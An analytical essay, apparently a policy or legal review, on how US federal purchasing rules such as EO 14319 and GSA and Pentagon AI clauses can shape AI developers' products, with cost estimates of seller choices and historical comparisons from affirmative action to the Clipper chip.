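That power is limited, though, because 41 U.S.C. 3306 lets a civilian agency include restrictive conditions in a specification only as far as its needs or another law require. Political neutrality clearly matters for a chatbot that answers the public's questions about voting, but far less for a model that only writes code. OMB's memorandum covers any language model an agency buys, whatever the use. A seller of coding tools would therefore have a better argument than a seller of general chatbots that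 the requirement exceeds the agency's needs.

The Pentagon's contracts need a separate check. The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) points out that the statute governing much defence buying lacks the phrase "economic and efficient system". Presidents have tended to cite only the Procurement Act, even for orders that cover defence contracts. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, lawyers would have to find authority for a Pentagon neutrality clause in the defence purchasing laws.

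Trump did not cite the Procurement Act, or any other purchasing statute, in EO 14319. The omission probably does not invalidate the order, since a president can usually tell his own officials which of several lawful choices to make. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order of that kind, President Bush's instructions on labour agreements in federal construction. The trial judge had found no statutory or constitutional authority for part of Bush's order, according to the Justice Department's brief in *Building and Construction v. Allbaugh*. The appeals court lifted the injunction against the order, which applied only "to the extent permitted by law".

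### Does the rule burden speech?

The government can choose what it pays for. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. But the government may not use its money to control what the recipient says elsewhere, a limit known as the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. In 2013 the Court held that the government could not require groups fighting HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for funding. Officials also may not drop a contractor for criticising them, as the Court held in a 1996 case about a man who hauled rubbish for a Kansas county.

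Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers EO 14319 permissible in Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*. He treats the Unbiased AI Principles as product specifications that apply only to the models the government buys, not to the rest of the seller's business. On this view, an agency that insists on a neutral chatbot is like a school that rejects a partisan textbook, which the publisher can still sell to others.

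The best reply is that a developer might be unable to afford one model for the government and another for the public, so the federal specification would in practice change what everyone gets. The developer could claim the model's answers as its own speech, or say that the public has a right to receive them without government interference. Rozenshtein thinks this argument is weak, partly because a developer can fine-tune one base model differently for different customers. It is even weaker if a few standing instructions for federal users are enough to comply.

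He also relies on two features of the order's text, both open to doubt. First, the neutrality principle covers only judgments that developers "intentionally encode", but the Pentagon's October 2026 procedure starts with an output that appears to violate the principles, whether or not anyone intended it. Second, sellers can comply by disclosing their system prompts or similar documents, but this may not satisfy the separate requirement that tools be neutral.

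The rule also may not be neutral. The order names only one ideology, DEI, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped design it, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that the policy would make companies conform to the administration's ideology. A lack of neutrality would matter a great deal if the government were regulating chatbots sold to the public, but it matters less for a purchase because, under Rust, the government may favour one message in a programme it pays for.

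On the text alone, the government has the better case. Its case would be much weaker if officials applied the principles to a company's other products, or ended a contract because an executive had criticised the president. A court could decide such a case on dates and emails. Anthropic's lawsuits against the government are the first big test of the retaliation rule for a frontier developer.

Courts have applied the same doctrine to Trump's other orders. In January 2025 he ordered agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts, and to make contractors and grantees certify that they ran no illegal DEI programmes. The plaintiffs challenged only specific provisions, and on 21 February 2025 a federal judge in Maryland blocked most of them (*Memorandum Opinion* (2025)). The Fourth Circuit suspended the injunction three weeks later and overturned it in February 2026. It reasoned that the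 certification only required compliance with existing law, and that Trump could set his own funding priorities.

Plaintiffs with a narrower claim did better. In Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump (2025), a judge in Illinois barred the Labor Department from enforcing the certification against a group that trains women for skilled trades, because the certification reached the group's speech outside its federal grants. In May 2025, a federal judge in Washington ruled for the law firm Perkins Coie without a trial and permanently blocked an order against it. Trump had told agencies to make contractors disclose any business with the firm, and the judge found that he was retaliating against it for its clients and cases. The government appealed, so the status of that ruling may have changed.

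### Did the agency follow the right procedure?

Most federal regulations go through public comment under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that Act exempts contracts. Purchasing rules have their own statute, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy Act, and GSA accepts in *Standardizing the Identification of Deviations in the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation* that this statute governs publication of the GSAR. Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, the comment requirement applies if a purchasing policy has a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. The agency must then publish the text in the Federal Register, take comments for at least 30 days, and wait at least 60 days after publication before the rule takes effect. It can skip the wait in "urgent and compelling" circumstances, but only temporarily.

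GSA's March 2026 draft would have been easy to challenge. GSA released it through a routine update of its schedule contracts and at first gave companies two weeks to comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). The June version is easier to defend. GSA published it in the Federal Register, took comments for 47 days and put a clause into effect 124 days after publication, so it could argue that it met the deadlines. A challenger would answer that GSA presented the notice as a request for feedback and that the final text differed too much from the version people commented on.

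GSA could also say that a class deviation is a stopgap and needs no comment period. But its July 2026 memo describes the GSAR as policies with "a significant effect beyond the internal operating procedures" of the agency, which is very close to the statute's test for when comment is required. The longer GSA uses the deviation without starting the formal rulemaking it has promised, the harder it is to call the deviation temporary.

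The approach is common across the government. The council that writes the FAR has been rewriting the whole regulation by deviation first and formal rules afterwards. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) describes how some parts reached the formal stage only in June 2026, with 30 days for comments. EO 14398, an order on contractors' DEI practices, appeared in the Federal Register on 31 March 2026. The new contract wording was ready by 20 April, and HHS's *FAR Class Deviation 2025-09* (2026) told the health department's buyers to follow it. GSA's own deviation for the related clause told its staff to wait for a clearance before enforcing it in full, so a clause can be in a signed contract before officials are ready to enforce all of it.

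### Who can sue, and when?

A plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the rule caused and a court can remedy. A contractor that has to follow the rule clearly qualifies, as the D.C. Circuit held in the case about workplace notices. In the vaccine case, seven states and a builders' association qualified because they or their members regularly bid for federal contracts. The route then depends on what has happened so far:

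- A company that wants to bid but objects to a term can protest to GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. It must do so before offers are due or it usually loses the objection.
- A company that has signed and faces termination must first make a claim to the contracting officer. It can then appeal to a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims.
- A company that objects to the policy itself can go to an ordinary federal court. In the strike case, business groups sued one week after Clinton signed the order. The government argued that the courts could not review a president's order, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed.

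A company sometimes needs two of these routes. In August 2025, in a dispute over cancelled health research grants, the Supreme Court left the challenge to the agency's guidance in federal district court and sent the claims over the cancellations to the Court of Federal Claims.

When a developer sells through a reseller, the reseller holds the contract and has the clearest right to protest, but the developer would have to change the model. Ordinary chatbot users are in an even weaker position to challenge a rule. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users who said officials had pressured platforms into removing their posts lacked standing, because they could not trace their injuries to the officials. Users who claimed that a purchasing rule had slanted a public chatbot would probably face the same objection.

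A successful suit may protect only the people who brought it. *Court Partially Lifts Nationwide Injunction of EO 14042 Contractor Vaccination Requirements* (2022) explains that the Eleventh Circuit narrowed a nationwide injunction against the vaccine mandate to the seven states and the association's members. The court also barred agencies from considering any bidder's compliance with the mandate when one of those states or members was competing. In 2025 the Supreme Court further limited such broad injunctions in Trump v. CASA. If one AI developer defeats a neutrality clause, its competitors may still have it in their contracts.

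### The checklist, applied to EO 14319

The left-hand column follows the text of the order in the Federal Register. The questions work for other purchasing orders too.

| Part of the order | What to ask | Answer for EO 14319 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | Does the president name a purchasing statute? | No. Agencies have to rely on their own buying powers, which cover product specifications |
| Section 1, on DEI | Does he link the rule to better purchasing? | Partly. He says bias makes answers less accurate, but makes no claim about cost. Challengers would quote this passage as evidence of viewpoint bias |
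| Section 1, last paragraph | Does he try to control sales to the public? | No. He says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, which helps its defence |
| Section 3, opening | Does the rule cover the product or the whole company? | The product. But it covers every use, including those where neutrality hardly matters |
| Section 3(a), truth-seeking | Does the agency need this? | Usually yes. This is the safest part |
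| Section 3(b), neutrality | Does it favour one viewpoint? | Arguably. This is the part most open to a speech claim, especially if officials apply it unevenly |
| Section 4(a)(ii), disclosure | Can a seller comply without changing its model? | Probably, by disclosing its instructions or tests, though the order leaves some doubt |
| Section 4(b)(i), contract terms | Did the agency use a lawful procedure to write the clause? | The order can't settle this. Check each agency's clause for Federal Register publication and a comment period |
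| Section 4(b)(ii), existing contracts | Can the agency impose the terms on a signed contract? | Only where that is practicable and the contract allows it. Otherwise it needs the seller's agreement |
| Section 5(b), "consistent with applicable law" | Can someone attack the order before an agency applies it? | It is harder, because officials must stay within the law. A challenge to a particular clause or termination is stronger |
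| Section 5(c), no enforceable rights | Does this stop all lawsuits? | No. Nobody can sue to enforce the order, but a seller can still argue that a clause breaks a statute or the Constitution |

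## Estimating how much pressure a government buyer can apply

A purchasing rule that survives in court may still not change the chatbots the public uses, because it binds a seller only in what it sells to the government. Sellers may apply the rule to all their customers anyway, since one product is cheaper to run than two. A frontier developer trains a base model at great cost and sells it in many forms, and each extra version needs its own testing, documentation and support. The Defense Department buys more technology than any other federal agency, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) suggests that the department's contract requirements can therefore become de facto rules outside the military. That is plausible, but it depends on costs, some of which can be roughly estimated from public figures.

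### The seller's three choices

A seller that faces a new government term can change its product for everyone, build a separate government version, or give up the sale. The cheapest choice depends on three yearly amounts:

- **R** is the revenue the seller loses if it gives up the sale.
- **S** is the cost of building and running a separate version.
- **C** is the cost of changing the main product, including revenue from customers who leave because they dislike the change.

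The seller should pick the smallest:

| Choice | Condition |
|---|---|
| Change the product for everyone | C < S and C < R |
| Build a separate government version | S < C and S < R |
| Give up the sale | R < S and R < C |

The public notices a difference only in the first case, so a big contract doesn't guarantee influence over the public product. If S is small, the government can spend billions and get only its own version.

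S depends on which part of the product the term affects. Standing instructions for federal users cost almost nothing, and a filter on the answers costs little more. Fine-tuning (extra training on a finished model) costs more, and a rule about the original training data could require a second training run. The neutrality duty in the Pentagon's templates would probably cost little to meet, unless officials reject standing instructions as a fix.

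C can even be negative. If businesses also want more accurate answers, the developer gains by improving the model for everyone, and would probably have done so without the government. GSA's final clause, with its "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, looks like this kind of term.

### What the government actually pays

The best-known figures come from the Pentagon, whose Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The amount it has obligated, or legally committed, is much lower. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists an obligation of $1,999,998 at signing for each of Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which is presumably xAI's contracting company. OpenAI's agreement,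 signed a month earlier, began with the same sum. The four ceilings total $800 million, and the initial obligations total just under $8 million.

Spending on OpenAI's agreement had hardly changed by the following spring. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page on a commercial site that republishes federal contract data, shows $2.0 million obligated in a record last modified on 31 March 2026. An amendment had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The matching record for Anthropic, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, also shows $2.0 million, but it dates from August 2025, so it would not show any later payments.

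These records may miss some spending. Tillipman (2026) reports in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Anthropic's Claude also runs on classified networks through Maven Smart System, a product of the defence contractor Palantir. She adds that OpenAI did not say what kind of contract its February 2026 Pentagon deal was. Spending on either could appear under another company or contract number.

Civilian agencies paid even less under GSA's OneGov programme. MeriTalk (2026) describes OpenAI's old and new deals, and ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) describes Anthropic's. Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026) gives the Google dates. GSA (2025) called the xAI price its lowest to date.

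| Developer | Introductory price per agency | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 for a year, from August 2025 | 50% off usage, with no licence fee or minimum order, from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, from August 2025 to 31 October 2026 after an extension | 40% off usage, with no minimum order |
| Google | $0.47 | The same price, after two extensions, until 28 February 2027 |
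| xAI | $0.42 for 18 months, from September 2025 | The offer should run until about March 2027 |

In May 2026, a GSA official said agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access to them, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). If each order had cost about $1, the developers would have received about $120 in total.

### How small R is

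The developers' revenue figures are less reliable than the contract figures. They are unaudited run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Axios relied on unnamed sources for *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Six weeks earlier, The Business Times had reported a run rate of just over $40 billion for OpenAI. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

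The table compares several estimates of R for OpenAI with the $70 billion figure. The lower rows are deliberately generous and use the $191 per user that agencies paid for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise before OneGov, a price GSA gave in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

| Estimate of R | Amount | Share of $70 billion | Status of the figure |
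|---|---|---|---|
| Obligated under the Pentagon agreement | $2 million in total | 0.003% | Federal contract data, March 2026 |
| The Pentagon ceiling, spread over two years | $100 million a year | 0.14% | Ceiling |
| OpenAI's 1 million government users at $191 | $191 million a year | 0.27% | Hypothetical. The user count is OpenAI's and includes state and local staff |
| All 3.4 million people with OneGov access at $191 | $649 million a year | 0.93% | Hypothetical |
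| Everything GSA says it has saved on AI | $1.6 billion | 2.3% | GSA's claim, covering all sellers since the programme began |

OpenAI earns $2 million in about 15 minutes. Using the $40 billion figure would make each share 75% larger, but the last would still be only 4%. Anthropic's Pentagon ceiling is similarly small, at 0.15% of its run rate per year.

If changing ChatGPT to meet a government term drove away 1% of OpenAI's revenue, the company would lose $700 million a year, more than it could earn by selling a subscription at the old price to every person with OneGov access. On direct revenue alone, a developer should accept a term that affects all its customers only if it would lose very little other business.

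R may grow now that agencies pay for what they use. OpenAI's deal also covers state, local and tribal governments, which together with federal agencies employ about 23 million people, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). If governments paid OpenAI $191 a year for each of a fifth of those employees, R would be about $880 million, or 1.3% of the run rate. But the federal government would control only part of that.

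### The government versions that already exist

Developers haven't published what a separate version costs them, but several already run one, so S can't be prohibitive. *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* (Ticong, 2025) lists ChatGPT Gov and custom national security models from OpenAI, Claude Gov from Anthropic, and Google systems that run air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks. Anthropic's announcement of its Pentagon agreement mentioned both Claude Gov and its ordinary business product, Claude for Enterprise.

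AI products sold to the government don't always use a different model. Under OneGov, agencies got ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI also sells to companies. The 2026 offer includes GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. Many products that run in environments with federal security approval may use the same model as the commercial version, on separate servers. The separate servers still make it easier to change the government's version later, because the developer can add instructions or filters there without affecting other customers.

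The public knows little about the usage terms. For civilian agencies, GSA (2026) says the new OpenAI agreement includes GSA's AI terms, which are meant to protect government data, and OpenAI says it doesn't train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise data. OpenAI has disclosed some of the language for its military contract, which allows any lawful use, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that refer to existing law and policy. OpenAI also says it deploys its models only in the cloud and keeps control of monitoring and safety filters. Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither company's full contract is public.

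Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI's technical control may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the written limits Anthropic wanted. That depends on whether the Pentagon is willing to tolerate OpenAI's control. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

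A government demand to remove limits is unlikely to spread to consumer products. A developer that removed the same limits for the public would face misuse and angry customers, so C would be high and the developer would most likely build a separate version for the government. The neutrality duty could spread more easily, since most users would probably not object to a chatbot that avoids taking political sides.

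### Pressures that revenue leaves out

A seller that turns down the government may lose more than the sale. If X stands for those other losses, the seller compares the cost of the change with R + X. In the earlier example, the change would cost OpenAI $700 million a year, and R is about $290 million, counting the Pentagon ceiling and the 1 million users at full price. X would have to exceed $410 million for the change to make sense. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of X, but its main parts are clear enough.

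The largest part of the government's pressure on AI developers may come through its contractors. They employ many people who use AI, and a contractor would rather buy tools that its federal contracts allow. GSA's March 2026 draft would have applied to contractors' internal tools. Holders of schedule contracts would have had 60 days to accept the terms or lose their place, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. A developer that rejected the terms could have lost the contractors' business along with the agencies'. This pressure is much weaker under the final text.

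Flow-down adds to the buyer's pressure, since a developer can't necessarily escape a term by avoiding government contracts. If the developer refuses terms that a reseller or an integrator such as Palantir has to pass on, that partner may have to replace the developer's model in its government product. If the partner doesn't want to run two models, it could replace the model elsewhere too.

Security authorisation makes it more expensive for a developer to stop selling to the government. A cloud service generally needs approval through FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking cloud security, before an agency uses it. A developer that has paid for the work of getting approved gets no return on that spending if it leaves. But the money is already spent, so it should affect the decision only through future sales that need the approval.

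A Pentagon contract may reassure cautious buyers such as banks, but it can also hurt a company's reputation. After OpenAI's February deal, hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI amended its terms within days. Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash rather than legal review.

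A government buyer's most direct threat is to exclude a company. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. An excluded company stands to lose far more than a $2 million obligation, and Anthropic has claimed losses in court. Other developers will have noticed the exclusion, but also that it did not hold everywhere. On 27 October, while Anthropic was still in litigation with the Pentagon, GSA gave agencies a new discount on Claude (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

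Rivals can make this pressure worse. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that he also asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon did so, a term could become standard in the industry's government sales without ever reaching the public.

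The False Claims Act makes giving up the sale more attractive because it lets the government recover triple damages from companies that bill it falsely. OMB's guidance calls compliance "material", a term that matters under the Act. Baker Botts warns that each invoice from a non-compliant seller could also bring a penalty. Triple damages on a $1 order are trivial, but they could matter under usage pricing, where bills are larger and more frequent.

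### How a cheap deal shifts power to the seller

Low introductory prices can later give the seller leverage over the government. Suppose switching to another chatbot would cost an agency K, including the time to retrain staff, transfer projects and rebuild routines. At renewal, the seller can charge up to K more than a rival before the agency would gain by leaving. K also makes the agency's threats less believable, because a seller that expects the agency to stay will treat R as small, even if the contract is large, and will resist terms it dislikes.

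Tillipman argued in a March 2026 paper that OneGov's prices had this effect. She told a webinar that agencies may not be technically tied to one product, but their staff are already tied by habit. The purchasing regulation warns against sellers who bid below cost to recover the money later, and she applies the same reasoning to OneGov. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, according to FedScoop. Agencies had a similar experience with a free Microsoft security upgrade that ProPublica investigated.

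Ask Sage, a competitor whose platform already gave the Army access to several models, filed a protest with GAO on 15 August 2025, days after GSA announced the $1 deals (Bell, 2025, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*). A company whose business is selling access to AI can hardly match a price of $1 for a whole agency. If such companies leave the market, agencies will have fewer alternatives when the discounts end.

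Central buying may also leave the agency that uses a chatbot with less control over the seller, if GSA stands between them. Horton, a former acting AI chief at the Transportation Department, told FedScoop that he needs "the hammer" himself to make a vendor meet its obligations. GSA's case for OneGov is that scattered agencies waste the government's buying power, which is true of price.

The first renewals were milder than Tillipman feared. OpenAI waived a fee of $15 per user per month, and because there is no minimum order, an agency can stop using ChatGPT or Claude without breaking a contract. Costs are harder to predict now that they rise with use. Tillipman's fears will be properly tested when the discounts expire. Staff may also make it hard for an agency to stop. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation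 had not approved.

### Should purchasing stand in for regulation?

Supporters of purchasing rules point to timing. Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that a legal review of a weapon can only decide whether the military may use it, whereas a purchase requirement can shape the design before the system exists. The article doesn't treat contracts as sufficient, since it also asks defence companies to set up their own internal controls. Another argument is practical: the government has to agree terms with its suppliers whether or not Congress ever passes an AI law, so those terms may as well be good ones.

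Tillipman accepts part of this. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), she says GSA's March draft addressed real gaps, including poor transparency, weak rights to leave a supplier and too little power to test. She objects to GSA putting these protections in the same clause as political conditions and sourcing rules.

She goes further on military AI. A contract binds only the companies that signed it, and the parties can amend it privately, whereas a statute applies to everyone until Congress changes it after a public debate. If the government breaks a limit in an ordinary contract, the contractor generally has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Other transaction agreements don't guarantee even that remedy, because the two sides must negotiate their own dispute process. The contractor could end the agreement, but by then the surveillance or strike would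 already have happened.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different problems. Purchasing works best when the government wants a safer or more reliable product than the seller would otherwise supply, and can test what it gets. The Lieber Institute article assumes a buyer of that kind. Purchasing works badly when the government needs restraining, because the government writes the terms and is the first to interpret them. Under an any-lawful-use term, for example, the Pentagon decides whether a use is lawful when the question arises.

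Some critics don't want companies to fill the gap either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argues that built-in technical limits can usefully back up the military's own controls, but elected institutions should decide on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Congress may do nothing for years while the military keeps using the models.

Purchasing rules also need officials to enforce them. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on Hegseth's strategy, the Pentagon has been losing contracting staff to retirements, buyouts and layoffs while the strategy gives those who remain more discretion to waive requirements. To enforce a neutrality or safety clause, somebody has to read the seller's documents, test the model and send the notice when it fails. If nobody does, the seller has a fourth choice, and the cheapest one, which is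 to sign the contract and change nothing.

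## Comparing with earlier purchasing rules that spread or failed

US presidents used federal purchases to change how companies behave long before AI, and some of those attempts worked. In some cases sellers changed what they did for all customers. In others they built something separate for federal customers, or signed the contract and carried on as before. There are few cases to compare. Economists have closely studied the anti-discrimination rules for contractors, but the evidence for the other cases is mostly sales figures and sellers' visible behavior.

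### Rules that spread

In March 1961 President Kennedy signed EO 10925, which required contractors to take "affirmative action" so that race, creed, colour and national origin played no part in how they treated workers. President Johnson's EO 11246 replaced it in September 1965 and put the Labor Department in charge of enforcement. Larger contractors had to write plans with hiring goals. The department could review the plans and bar offenders from federal work, though it rarely barred any.

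The department estimates that contractors employ about a fifth of American workers. The duty generally covered a contractor's whole workforce, including people who never worked on a federal project, so a company couldn't keep one hiring policy for government work and another for everything else.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by most large employers, whether or not they were contractors, so researchers compare contractors with other companies to find what the orders added. The economist Jonathan Leonard found that black workers' share of jobs grew faster at contractors in the late 1970s. Conrad Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, followed workplaces as they came under the rule and as they left it. Five years after a workplace came under the rule, black workers' share of its jobs was 0.8 percentage points higher on average. The effect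 was small, but the share kept rising at a similar pace after the workplace no longer had to comply. Miller thinks the rule pushed employers to find better ways of screening applicants, which they then had no reason to drop.

EO 11246 lasted 59 years, until Trump revoked it in January 2025 in the same order that required contractors to certify they ran no illegal DEI programmes. Miller's finding suggests that some of its effect will outlast it. But he studied companies that were no longer covered by a rule that still applied to others, whereas contractors now have a reason to undo what the old rule encouraged.

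Energy Star spread faster and with less argument. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the label in 1992 for computers that switch to a low-power state when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that qualified, with some exceptions. The government was the world's largest computer buyer but accounted for a small share of all sales. Manufacturers already had the power-saving technology from laptops, and adding it to a whole range was cheaper than building a separate model for the government. By EPA's estimates, most new personal computers and nearly all monitors qualified by the end of the decade. Nobody can say how much of that was due to the order, because the label also appealed to other buyers. Many offices switched the feature off, which reduced the energy savings.

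An older example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling data that the government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified information. Its standards office, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the method in full, so any manufacturer could build it. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, by the law professor Froomkin (1996), notes that DES was the de facto international standard by the 1990s, even though the US often refused to let companies export it. Federal purchasing helped, but banks also needed a common method, and there is no good measure of how much each contributed.

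### Rules that mostly stayed inside government

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Sellers usually fill out a standard form describing how far their product complies. Large companies such as Microsoft built accessibility features into the products they sell to everyone, since a separate accessible operating system would make little sense. But agencies often accepted the form without testing the product. GSA's government-wide assessment for 2023 found that fewer than a third of the most-viewed federal web pages, documents and videos it covered fully met the standard. The rule has probably improved mainstream software, but the government still routinely breaks it.

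FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, has stronger checks. OMB set it up in 2011 and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under the traditional process:

1. The provider works out whether a breach would do low, moderate or high damage, which determines how many security controls it must put in place. The controls come from a NIST catalogue, and a moderate system needs about 300 of them.
2. An accredited outside assessor tests the controls.
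3. An agency that wants the service reviews the results and authorises it.
4. Other agencies can reuse the same file instead of starting again.
5. The provider keeps reporting vulnerabilities and has a fresh assessment each year.

GAO found in 2019 that FedRAMP authorisations had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years, but that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use the programme. ProPublica has since investigated how rigorous the programme's reviews are. In 2025 GSA began replacing much of the paperwork with automated checks.

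Amazon and Microsoft responded to FedRAMP by building separate cloud regions for government customers. It also reached some buyers outside the federal government. States set up a similar programme, and the Pentagon requires contractors that store its sensitive data in the cloud to use services with equivalent security. But ordinary business customers may be on servers that never went through FedRAMP review.

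### The network standard that agencies avoided

In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers often could not communicate. International standards bodies designed a set of network rules called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) to fix this, and the US government backed OSI. From August 1990, a policy called GOSIP required agencies to ask for OSI when buying new network products.

Agencies already had an alternative to OSI in TCP/IP, the rules that the internet still uses. The Defense Department had paid for its development, and it came with many computers at no extra charge. OSI products were late, expensive and less tested. Sellers offered OSI as an option but kept developing TCP/IP, while agencies obtained waivers or bought the OSI software and didn't use it. NIST dropped the requirement in 1995.

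The government was a very large buyer of networks, and it had a finished technical standard. But a network's value depends on who else is on it, and by then universities and companies were on the internet. Federal staff wanted to use it too, so officials were trying to enforce the rule against their own colleagues.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone's base and its handset and scrambled calls with the DES cipher. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), by a cryptographer who was then starting out at AT&T's Bell Labs, reports that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, offered its own chip as a replacement.

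The Clipper chip scrambled calls with a secret method called Skipjack, which was much stronger than DES. In return, the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two offices. At the start of a call, each chip sent a block of data containing that call's key in encrypted form. Police with a court order could get both halves of the chip's key, unlock the block and listen. Officials called this key escrow.

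Congress had given the president no power to impose such a chip on the public, so officials turned to purchasing. In February 1993 the FBI's director sent the White House a briefing on the plan (Sessions 1993). AT&T would have made 10,000 devices by April, and the government would buy 9,000 of them, fitted with Clipper chips, for about $1,000 each. The leading option for funding the $9 million purchase was a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

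AT&T agreed, recalling the DES model and announcing a Clipper model when the government unveiled the chip in April 1993. The government had little influence over the wider encryption market, but because it was about to buy nine-tenths of this product's first batch, AT&T changed the product for every customer.

Froomkin explains how wider adoption was supposed to follow. People who wanted to hold secure calls with the government would need compatible equipment. Each purchase would give others more reason to buy it, and large federal orders would lower the price until devices without escrow struggled to compete. The government's endorsement would also help.

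That endorsement came in February 1994 as a federal standard. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) calls use of the chip "totally voluntary", even for agencies. Its main legal effect was to let agencies specify Clipper without first getting a waiver from DES. NIST had received comments from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry and individual comments were hostile, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of them. NIST answered many objections by pointing out that nobody had to use the standard. It also left the secret parts of the chip out of the standard, so buyers had to rely on the NSA to certify that a device complied.

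### How outsiders weakened the Clipper plan

Journalists, privacy groups and a researcher put pressure on the plan. The New York Times reporter John Markoff broke the story in April 1993, and Blaze and his colleagues at Bell Labs learned of the plan from the newspaper, even though their employer was making the device.

CPSR (1993), a group of computer professionals, then requested records on why the government had developed the chip and what alternatives it had considered. By June, about two months after the launch, the programmer John Gilmore and the lawyer Lee Tien had obtained Defense Department memos, which Gilmore posted online. In Gilmore (1993), *Some FOIA results re Clipper*, a memo from 30 April describes AT&T as "suitably incentivised by promises of Government purchases". Its author also found the industry's commercial objection persuasive: foreign customers would not choose American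 products with a known way in for the US government when they could buy others without one.

The FBI was slower. It told Gilmore it would need a year, and the important files emerged only in August 1995, when EPIC (1995), a privacy group, released them. In February 1993 the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had told the White House that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, which would require legislation. Yet in May 1994 a senior Justice Department official assured senators that the administration had "absolutely no intention" of mandating a particular kind of encryption. The documents don't prove that she lied, because they show what the agencies thought necessary, not what the White House had decided. The FBI also withheld many documents and heavily redacted the rest.

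The technical flaw got the most prominent news coverage. The NSA had lent Blaze a computer card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. He noticed that a receiving chip checked the block of escrow data using only a 16-bit code, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could keep trying random blocks until one passed. The two devices would then communicate with Skipjack's full protection, but the police could not use the block.

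Someone leaked Blaze's draft, and The New York Times (1994) put the story on its front page on 2 June. The paper also quoted Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist on the government's review team, who did not think the flaw undermined Clipper. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Finds Flaw in Touted 'Clipper Chip'* described a "basic flaw in coding technology", which could have led readers to think that Clipper calls were easy to overhear. The flaw Blaze found was a problem for the police, but it left users' calls as secret as before.

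NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued the same day, quotes Blaze's estimate that the trick took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call. That delay matters less for email, which the card could also encrypt. NIST added that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would find it simpler to use a device without escrow. This was a fair reply to Blaze, but critics had been making the same argument against the whole scheme for a year.

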